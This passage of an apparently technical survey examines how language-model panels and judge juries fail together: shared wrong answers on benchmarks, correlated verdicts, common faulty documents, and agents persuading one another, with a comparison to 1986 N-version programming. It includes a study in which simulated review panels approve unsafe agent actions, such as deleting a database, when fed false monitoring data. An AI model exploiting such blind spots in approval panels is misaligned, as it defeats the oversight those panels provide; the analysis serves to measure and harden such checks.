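U was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA, but a unanimous answer was three times as likely to be wrong on GPQA. The panel rarely agreed on GPQA, so its few shared errors were a large share of the answers it released. The perfect AIME scores are based on only ten unanimous answers in one year and six in the other.

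Errors in the answer key could account for all of the GSM8K figure of 1.4%, or about 18 questions, since Vendrow and colleagues found flaws in about 5% of that set. The MATH-500 figure is also uncertain. Liu reports 0.4%, or two problems, in the main results, but no unanimous errors among 530 mathematics problems in the same paper's case study.

The law's average error of about one percentage point matters little for MMLU-Pro but a lot where U is small. On OlympiadBench, the law predicts only about half the measured rate. The simpler version, with a single attractor answer, does worse, predicting 0.5% on OlympiadBench and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Liu took the inputs from the same questions the law was predicting, so this comparison tests the shape of the law, not its ability to forecast. In a stricter test, Liu took the attractor rates from the other six question sets and predicted how often the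 panel's most common answer would be right. These predictions were still within 2.4 points on average, but Liu does not report the same test for U. An operator who needs U to be below 1% could not rely on a prediction with errors of this size.

Programs need a different definition of agreement, because two correct programs seldom have the same text. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks, Liu counted programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on the same inputs, about 25 per task. All four models agreed on 147 tasks, and the agreed programs failed the held-out tests on about 7 of them. U was therefore about 4.3% and the accepted-answer error rate about 4.8%. On the 17 tasks where the panel split, 53% of the chosen programs passed.

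### The six shared errors on GPQA

Two of the panel's six unanimous errors on GPQA were marking errors, as described earlier. One was the pH question, and the other was a physics question on which the models answered "1, 2, and 4" and the key had "1, 2, 4". Without these two, 4 of the 26 unanimous answers (15%) were wrong.

Liu traces the other four to assumptions or habits that the models share:

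- Asked for an enthalpy of formation, all four models answered 1900 kJ/mol. The key gives 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity per gram instead of per mole.
- Given the energy of an absorption line from a distant source, all four identified the 21 cm line of hydrogen and answered accordingly. The key's answer is the cold atomic interstellar medium.
- Asked how many revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, all four answered 2500. The key gives 3536, which is larger by a factor of √2, so the models probably differ from the key in one modeling step and did not make scattered arithmetic slips.
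- Asked for the product of a fluorination reaction, all four named the right compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

These cases support the idea of an attractor answer, but they also raise the question of whether the models saw the four answer options that GPQA questions normally have. A model that had calculated 1900 kJ/mol and then saw options in kJ/g would have noticed the difference in units and could have converted its answer.

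The panel's overall scores raise the same question. Its most common answer was right on only 36.9% of GPQA questions and 45.8% of MMLU-Pro questions. In Chen's tests, the best model scored 84.6% on multiple-choice GPQA, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also in Liu's panel, scored 85.0% on a sample of MMLU-Pro. Decoding settings are unlikely to explain the gap. For single answers, Liu used greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token), which does not normally halve a model's score.

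The prompt is a more likely cause. Its instructions are to number the steps, name each intermediate quantity and finish with a final answer. They do not require that answer to be a letter, although Liu says that the grading program matched letters. The template has a place for the problem but no separate place for the options. If the prompts did not include the options, the models had to answer without choices, and the program may have marked many right answers wrong because they were not letters.

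This would also undermine Liu's explanation of the MMLU-Pro result, which is that wrong answers coincide because there are only ten options. Some of the 143 unanimous errors there could be right answers in the wrong form, as two of the six on GPQA were. Liu's case study covers only GPQA. Until someone repeats the test with the options visible, the MMLU-Pro and GPQA figures are weak evidence of how often panels fail on multiple-choice questions. The mathematics results do not have this problem, because those questions have no options to leave out.

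### Two measurements on the same mathematics problems

On MATH-500, Chen's W is 5.2% and Liu's unanimous-wrong rate is 0.4%. Liu's rate may be lower because the two figures count different events. The difference in pool size should have the opposite effect. Adding models to a pool can only lower W, so Chen's 67 models should all fail less often than a few models would.

Liu's other results suggest that Chen's conditions were harsher. Liu sampled 12 answers per problem from Qwen3-235B, and at least one was right on 493 of the 500 problems. At most seven of the 17 problems that every model in Chen's pool got wrong can be among the other seven, so Qwen3-235B solved at least 10 of the 17 at least once in Liu's test. Chen's pool also included a version of Qwen3-235B. The model had more attempts per problem in Liu's test, but Chen's 67 models together had more than 12. The accuracy scores also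 suggest harsher conditions. No model in Chen's pool scored above 83.6% on the 330 problems, whereas a majority vote among Qwen3-235B's 12 samples was right on 95.2% of the full set of 500.

The likely causes are the marking program and limits on answer length. Chen corrected an earlier marking program that had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and acknowledges that the current one may still penalize long-winded answers. Chen also reran some questions because the answers had been cut off.

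This matters for the claim that correlations underpredict W, because a marking program that rejects every correct answer to a problem acts as a common shock, making all the models appear to fail at once. The copula predicted about 7 all-wrong problems on MATH-500, so ten spurious ones would explain the whole excess. Removing them would also lower the fitted correlation, and with it the prediction, so some excess might remain. The programming test is better protected against this error, because Chen kept a problem only if the marking program accepted a known correct solution, and allowed three times the official time limit so that slow but correct programs could pass. The excess there is therefore better evidence of real shared failures, although it rests on far fewer cases.

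### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, which covers 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

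For a panel of two under a unanimity rule, U is this matching rate multiplied by the rate at which both models are wrong. If both are wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, U is 6%. In larger panels, wrong models all match less often. If wrong models pick independently from the same distribution of wrong answers to each question, and two of them match 60% of the time on four-option questions, then three all match between 40% and 47% of the time.

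Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict how often two models match on their shared errors. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy was a stronger predictor. Two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers matched on about 60% of their shared errors, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate matched on about 74%.

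Errors in the answer key may cause part of this effect. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so questions with a wrong key make up a growing share of their recorded errors. Good models tend to give the same answer to these questions, which raises the measured correlation. The questions that two strong models both miss may also have unusually tempting wrong answers. Neither explanation makes the correlation harmless to an operator, but if the first is right, part of the correlation comes from mistakes in the key rather than mistakes by the models.

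Models released under different company names can still behave alike. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A panel of the two would have had a U of about 22%, almost the same as the error rate of either model alone.

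Choosing models from different developers usually reduces shared errors, but only slightly. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. For two models that are each wrong on 10% of tasks, these correlations mean both are wrong on 7.1%, 5.7% and 5.2% of tasks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. On GSM8K and AIME 2025, however, models from the same family had slightly less correlated errors than models from different families. On a mixture of four question sets, Chen measured correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them.

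A more direct way to choose a panel might be to compare how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately. They also repeated the measurement with the bytes of each response shuffled, which let them remove the effect of using the same characters and isolate similarity in the order of the text.

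They then gave the models ten sets of graded questions and measured how often each pair made the same mistake. Among the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, they calculated the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. They subtracted the share expected by chance and rescaled the result so that 1 means complete agreement. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions and at least one on 36%, a ratio of 11%. If two wrong models choose the same answer half the time, the share expected by chance is 5.6%. An observed share of 20% would then give a score of (0.20 − 0.056) / (1 − 0.056), or 0.15.

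The most similar fifth of pairs by compression had an average score of 0.167, and the least similar fifth had 0.086. The association had the same sign on all ten question sets after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Similarity of meaning on its own had no clear association with shared errors. An operator could learn something about a possible panel from its models' ordinary writing, without any graded tasks. But Tieman and Markou tested only pairs, and did not check whether panels chosen this way have a lower U.

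Even the least similar pairs of models shared errors more often than the chance level. The chance level allows for wrong answers that attract many models, but it uses each model's overall error rate, as if every question were equally hard. The variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described would therefore be enough to produce scores above zero, even for models with no hidden common origin.

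### Shared errors in a new set of questions

Most of these tests use old, public question sets. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues instead had law students and legal staff write new questions, which experts reviewed. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without access to outside sources. On questions that some models got wrong, 87% of those models, on average, chose the same wrong option.

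That percentage is probably higher than the corresponding rate for pairs. The wording suggests that it is the average share of wrong models that chose the most common wrong option. If so, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and three wrong models picking at random among three wrong options would average 63%. The figure still points to strong attractor answers, but it is not comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

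A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. The models' wide range in quality also matters, because the weakest was right on only 57.7% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so W was only 1.6%, or five questions. U was much higher than W for a rule that always releases the most common answer.

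The paper also classifies the likely causes of the five all-wrong cases. In two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a specific answer instead. Another asked about a resolution whose text was missing from the prompt. The fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. Only the first two are clearly mistakes by the models. The missing text is an example of a common shock, which could easily occur in real use if a system sent the same incomplete file to every panel member. On an ambiguous or contested question, whether an answer counts as wrong depends on which reading the answer key adopts.

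### Preferences for an answer letter

On multiple-choice questions, models can also appear to share knowledge gaps because some of them tend to pick a particular letter. Ali tested 24 models on 500 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test (*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, 2026). Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together more than differences in overall skill would explain. Such groups might reflect a shared lack of knowledge about some subject.

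Ali then moved the options to new letters and asked the questions again. The largest pattern moved with the correct letter, as it should if a letter preference caused it. A pattern caused by a lack of knowledge should have stayed with the questions. The largest pattern depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. Without that model, the pattern shrank to within the range that differences in skill and guessing could produce, although a smaller pattern remained.

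Counting a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions removes most of the benefit of guessing. With this stricter marking, the remaining excess was barely detectable and seemed to depend on two pairs of near-identical models, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B.

Ali's analysis shows that a single biased member, or two versions of almost the same model, can produce an apparent knowledge gap across a whole pool. It does not show that models fail independently, because it accounts for some questions being harder than others for all models, which is the main source of joint failure in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. It also uses only records of right and wrong answers, so it cannot detect a shared preference for one wrong option.

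How researchers run a test can have a similar effect. When Ali sampled one model repeatedly with a separate random seed for each answer, he detected no groups of questions that rose and fell together. Groups appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or had the same worked examples in the prompt. In one run, Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters from those examples. A panel whose members all receive the same examples could have the same problem.

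The position of the answer options affects agreement within a single model too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed tests in which 53 students sampled models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Accepting answers at that level of agreement would give a U of about 37%. Shuffling the options showed that part of the agreement came from their positions. The smaller GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

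An operator who uses multiple-choice prompts can reduce this source of error by giving each member the options in a different order and comparing the content of the chosen options instead of their letters. A preference for "A" would then lead members to different answers, which a unanimity rule would reject.

### What question sets leave out

Models may have seen public questions and their answers during training. If so, joint failures look rarer than they would be on new tasks of the same kind. New questions, such as those on Colombian law, reduce this risk, but only until someone publishes them and developers train new models on them.

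Better marking can also make a test less representative. Chen's check on the programming problems removed 77 of 140 candidates, mostly because they had no short reference solution in Python. The remaining 63 are hard contest problems with complete specifications and automatic tests. The W of 7.9% on these problems does not estimate the rate for ordinary software work, where requests are often incomplete and a program can pass its tests while doing the wrong thing.

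Perhaps the largest gap is between choosing an answer and writing one. The best model in the Colombian test was right on 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions. On 737 questions that required a written answer, no model averaged more than 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of question, so multiple choice is useful for comparing them, but it greatly overstates how reliable their written advice would be. Multiple-choice tests also cannot measure U for written advice, because two legal opinions can reach the same conclusion while citing different laws, and the operator would first have to decide whether that counts as agreement.

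## Panels of judges, and panels whose members share evidence or confer

Developers use panels of judges to grade other models, clean training data and approve actions that software agents propose. The probability models above apply to judges too, but a judge has fewer ways to be wrong, so shared errors are harder to notice. Members may also read the same documents or one another's arguments, which adds to the dependence between them.

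### Why wrong verdicts match

When judges can only accept or reject an answer, there is only one wrong verdict, so judges that are all wrong always agree. Disagreement therefore cannot reveal their errors, as it can on questions with several options. This corresponds to an attractor rate of 1 in Liu's law. In the earlier three-member example, raising the attractor rate from 0.5 to 1 increases U under unanimity from 0.24% to 1.9%.

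When judges split between two verdicts, at least one of them is right. If every judge makes the same error, no disagreement warns of it. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples of this from fact checking. In one, three judges all accepted the claim that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013, although the correct date was July 12. When given a reference text with the correct date, all three rejected the claim. These are selected cases and do not give a rate, but they involve the kind of small factual detail that several models could easily miss together.

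Judges can also agree consistently with each other even when none of them predicts the outcome well. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. After correcting for chance, two judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the real results. Repeating a judge added little, since sixteen votes were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones.

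### Nine judges

For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, Kohli tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as judges on three main datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset and counted the most common label among 100 human annotators as correct. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two responses.

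| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible verdicts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

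At the correlation between judges on MNLI, a panel of any size provides at most about 2.6 effective votes, and five judges provide 1.96. The majority vote on MNLI was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average judge but only 0.2 points more accurate than the best one. On the other datasets, it was less accurate than the best judge. However, finding the best judge requires graded tasks, so a panel may still be sensible for an operator who has none.

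All nine judges gave the same MNLI label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A unanimity rule would have had a coverage of 31.9%, a U of 2.9% and an accepted-answer error rate of 9.1%. Kohli puts the error rate for unanimous independent judges at about 0.02%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of these they split between the two wrong labels, so a unanimity rule would have caught the error. If there had been only one wrong label, all 51 errors would have gone undetected.

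Some of these errors are debatable, since 36 of the 51 items came from the third of the sample on which the human annotators disagreed most. But ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 votes.

Kohli also concludes that shared difficulty explains little of the gap between the panel and independent judges, about 7% on MNLI with three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree. A pair of sentences that people find easy may be hard for all nine models, which would count as difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. The result rules out human disagreement as the main cause, but variation in difficulty for the models could still explain much of the correlation.

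Changes to the setup did not make the judges independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling more randomly left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven model families reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap, except for one unstable method that helped on some sets and hurt on another.

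In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent votes. The effective number of votes does not determine how often a unanimous verdict is wrong, so it does not support the paper's claim that even a unanimous verdict from all ten contains only 3.5 judges' worth of evidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports much higher correlations, 0.94 to 0.97, for juries made of one repeated Qwen3 model. Such juries are worth barely more than one vote at any size. The paper also finds that mixing model families does not make errors independent if the judges still share a prompt.

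### A panel that beat all its judges

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same number of effective votes in a larger panel, but theirs did better than any of its members. Each judge read an online shopping product description and a claimed attribute, such as the color silver for a laptop stand, and decided whether the description supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The panel had 21 configurations, made from seven models by different developers with three prompts each, and all of them judged 12,726 products.

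Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The formula for effective votes describes the raw average of the votes exactly only if the judges' errors have equal variances (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026), and these judges ranged from 76% to 92% in accuracy. The majority vote matched the reference labels on 95.0% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

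Part of this lead may come from the reference labels. The program that generated the product texts also labeled each one. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. An expert decided the rest. On the accepted products, the majority is therefore right by definition, and any judge that dissented is wrong.

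An expert who audited 400 accepted labels overturned 12, which implies an error rate of about 2.4% among all accepted labels after weighting the sample. Counting those errors against the panel's majority vote lowers its accuracy from 95.0% to about 92.9%. The best judge's accuracy would also change, by up to 2.1 points in either direction, depending on how often it was right to dissent. The panel's true lead could therefore be nearly three points, or the best judge could be about one point ahead. A second annotator overturned only 5 of the 400, and by that estimate the panel stays ahead.

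The tasks also differ in that a product description often makes the answer clear, while human readers disagree on many of the MNLI items. The average configuration in the product panel was wrong on 12% of tasks, compared with 32% for the nine judges on MNLI. A majority vote corrects errors only where most members are right. Voting cut the average error rate by more than half in the product panel but by only about a seventh on MNLI. The effective number of votes is similar in the two panels, so it does not predict this difference.

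Unanimous verdicts were more reliable too. All 21 configurations agreed on 36% of products, and the auditors found no errors in a sample of 100 of these. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of this size would contain no errors about one time in twenty, so the rate is probably well below the 9.1% on MNLI.

Adding a different kind of evidence can make a panel more accurate. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) gave panels of code judges the result of running the program's tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, but replacing one vote on the majority side with the test result raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The test result alone was more accurate still, at 87.6%. Replacing one vote can change a majority decision only if the margin is a single vote, so the method cannot correct a unanimous error in a panel of three or more. Under a unanimity rule, however, one failed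 test would be enough to block the release.

### When members read the same evidence

Many systems search for documents and pass the same results to every panel member. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 34 models, from the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 169 multiple-choice radiology questions with and without a report on the topic. A separate program searched Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and wrote one report per question, so every model read the same text.

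| | Question only | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models giving the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions on which it was wrong | 16 | 20 |
| Questions on which at least 80% of models agreed on a wrong answer | 1 | 3 |
| Questions that the best single model got right | 148 | 154 |

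The report made the average model more accurate but did not improve the vote. Without the report, the most common answer was right more often than any single model. With it, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got five more questions right than the vote did. Under a rule that releases an answer when at least 80% of models agree, U rose from 0.6% without the report to 1.8% with it. The counts of wrong answers are small enough that chance could explain the increase, but they show no sign of the drop one might expect from more accurate models.

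A likely reason is that the report mostly helped weaker models, such as Gemma-3-4B, which rose from 51% to 71%. A vote can often correct weak models' scattered mistakes without the report, but it cannot correct a mistake that a misleading report causes in most members at once. On at least one question, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points when they received the report. By contrast, the reference texts in *JuryProbe* turned unanimous wrong verdicts into unanimous right ones because the texts contained the correct facts.

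He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated faulty sources. They programmed the faults in, and their reviewers were random draws with preset probabilities of error, not AI models. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the simulated panel of three approved when a source was faulty.

| | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One source, one model | 97.3% | 74.4% |
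| One source, three models | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources, one model | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three sources, three models | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The simulation's "models" were only labels in the program, so the small effect of changing them is not evidence about whether real models from different developers would trust the same false source. If each reviewer has about a 90% chance of accepting the false information, all three accept it about 73% of the time. Requiring unanimity helps here only because the program gave each reviewer a separate chance to resist the fault. Real models might have no such chance. In one of He and Yu's examples, reviewers consider a proposal to delete a copy of a database, and the monitoring data falsely shows that no one is using it. Nothing in that data would give a careful reader a reason to object. He and Yu specified 120 tasks of this kind for testing real models but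 did not run the test.

They also propose checking a panel's design before use by counting the fewest faults that could affect as many reviewers as are needed to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of them read the same source, the count is one, because a single fault in that source could affect all three. Adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required cannot increase the count.

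### When members confer

In a discussion, one member can persuade the others of a mistaken answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, had AI agents replay 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one human participant's pre-discussion answer. The agents all used the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, people reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for agents in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

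Shao also ran the agents without letting them see one another's messages. The results below assume that a panel releases an answer whenever all its members agree.

| | Coverage | U | Accepted-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, messages hidden | 31.0% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Chat mode, messages visible | 87.0% | 32.0% | 37% |
| Reasoning mode, messages hidden | 91.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning mode, messages visible | 100% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

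In chat mode, discussion produced many more right answers but also many more wrong ones. In reasoning mode, it made the results worse, because some groups agreed on a wrong answer, which agents working alone had never done. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not run that version with messages hidden, so it is unclear how much of this came from discussion. All of these rates are probably too high for ordinary panels, since only about 11% of the reasoning-mode agents' starting answers were right.

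Discussion can overturn a correct majority. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, ran 1,414 discussions among 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The agents judged claims about climate over eight rounds, each reading messages from some of the others. When 24 of the 32 started with the right verdict, a majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time, but after the discussion the correct side won 28% to 45% of the time, depending on how many messages each agent read.

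The cause was a tendency to affirm whatever a claim asserted. When Fukushima reworded the false claims as denials, so that affirming them became correct, nearly all the agents ended up with the correct answer. A panel that asks its judges whether an answer is correct could have the same weakness. Asking some of the judges whether the answer is wrong might turn a shared tendency to say yes into visible disagreement, although Fukushima did not test mixed wording within a group.

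The tendency to favor affirmation depends on the model. Groups of Qwen3 8B did not consistently show it, and Fukushima detected no such preference in Llama 3.3 70B when testing that model alone.

Fukushima also tried to predict the group outcomes from tests on single agents. The first prediction failed because it used the model's average response to a different set of claims. When the same method used each claim's own measured bias, it reproduced the results for Llama 3.1 8B and correctly predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions for Qwen3 8B. Tests on single agents can therefore help predict a group's behavior, but they have to use the same claims and measure how an agent responds to messages from others.

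### Testing the panel as it will run

An error rate measured on members working alone does not apply to a panel that shares prompts, documents or discussion. In Shao's chat-mode groups, the rate measured with messages hidden would have understated U by a factor of almost seven. The test therefore has to use the same prompts, document search and discussion rules that the panel will use.

The test also has to include faulty evidence about as often as it occurs in practice. Suppose U is 0.5% when the documents are sound, one task in a hundred comes with a false document, and the panel releases the resulting wrong answer on 80% of those tasks. The overall U is then 1.3%. A test with only sound documents would miss more than half of the undetected errors.

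When a panel confers, the operator can record each member's answer before that member reads the others' messages. If the operator releases an answer only when all members gave it both before and after the discussion, U is no higher than it would be without discussion. In Shao's chat-mode groups, this rule would have released answers on at most 31% of tasks.

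## Experiments with redundant programs

Most graded question sets have at most a few thousand questions, too few to measure joint failures that happen once in ten thousand tasks. Programs allow much larger tests. After several people or AI models write programs from the same specification, a computer can run them all on a million inputs and compare every output with a reference program's. Each program is a panel member, and each input is a task.

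### The experiment of 1986

Early advocates of N-version programming assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without discussing the work. Each program had to read radar points for a simple anti-missile system, check fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

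Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them and made joint failures look rarer. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 yes/no results, and a program failed if it crashed or if any result differed from the reference program's. Six programs never failed, 23 (including those six) were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

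Knight and Leveson counted the inputs on which at least two programs failed and compared the count with what independence would produce. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that no program fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one program fails, P₁, is a sum of 27 similar products, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail on 127 of a million inputs. The observed count was 1,255, about ten times as high. The standard deviation under independence would be only about 11, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

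Some programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

Some students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by computing the angle at one of the points, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reports apparently different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts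 of the solution. Both findings fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

The task may exaggerate the dependence, however. Many of its conditions are true if any group of points meets some requirement, so a mistake about one group changes the result only if no other group meets it. Suppose that mistakes can change the result on only 5% of inputs, and that on those inputs two programs err independently with probability 1% each. Each program then fails on 0.05% of all inputs and both fail on 0.0005%, which is 20 times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, therefore suggests that the launch problem could be close to a worst case for this effect.

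### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 tests were too few for critical software, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams following a stricter process produced very few identical faults.

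In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The UCLA experiment with six teams had counted faults instead of joint failures, so it could not test whether programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose developers had used a process close to the one the critics recommended. The results of that experiment also contradicted the assumption of independent failures.

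The development process matters, as the critics argued. Bishop's review reports that a majority vote of three programs failed about 4 times less often than a single program in the NASA experiment, and about 13 times less often in a later flight-control experiment with better specifications and more testing.

Knight and Leveson counted a system of three programs as failed whenever two of them failed. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that such a system gives a wrong result only if the two errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has also failed. Joseph's definition of failure corresponds to U, while Knight and Leveson's also includes cases in which the system stops because its programs disagree.

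The choice made little difference in this experiment. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same failures as before. When two programs in a system of three failed together, they must therefore have had at least one wrong result in common. They could still have differed on other results, so requiring all 241 to match might have caught some of these cases.

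### The repetition with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write, run and correct code. They used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. Of these, 48 passed the 200-test screen. Of the 21 that failed, 12 had not produced the required program at all.

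The table compares the two experiments, with all failure counts given per million inputs. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports the 1986 averages, and the last row is calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
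| Expected number if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Expected average for three if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but majority votes among three of the agents' programs did worse than majority votes among three of the students'. The two experiments used different random inputs, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the results are what one would expect if the agents made fewer mistakes but more often made the same ones.

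Most of the agents' joint failures came from one geometric error. Two of the conditions require a program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, the circumcircle can be far too large. For example, the points (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of 5.05, so the faulty programs wrongly reject them when the given radius is 2.

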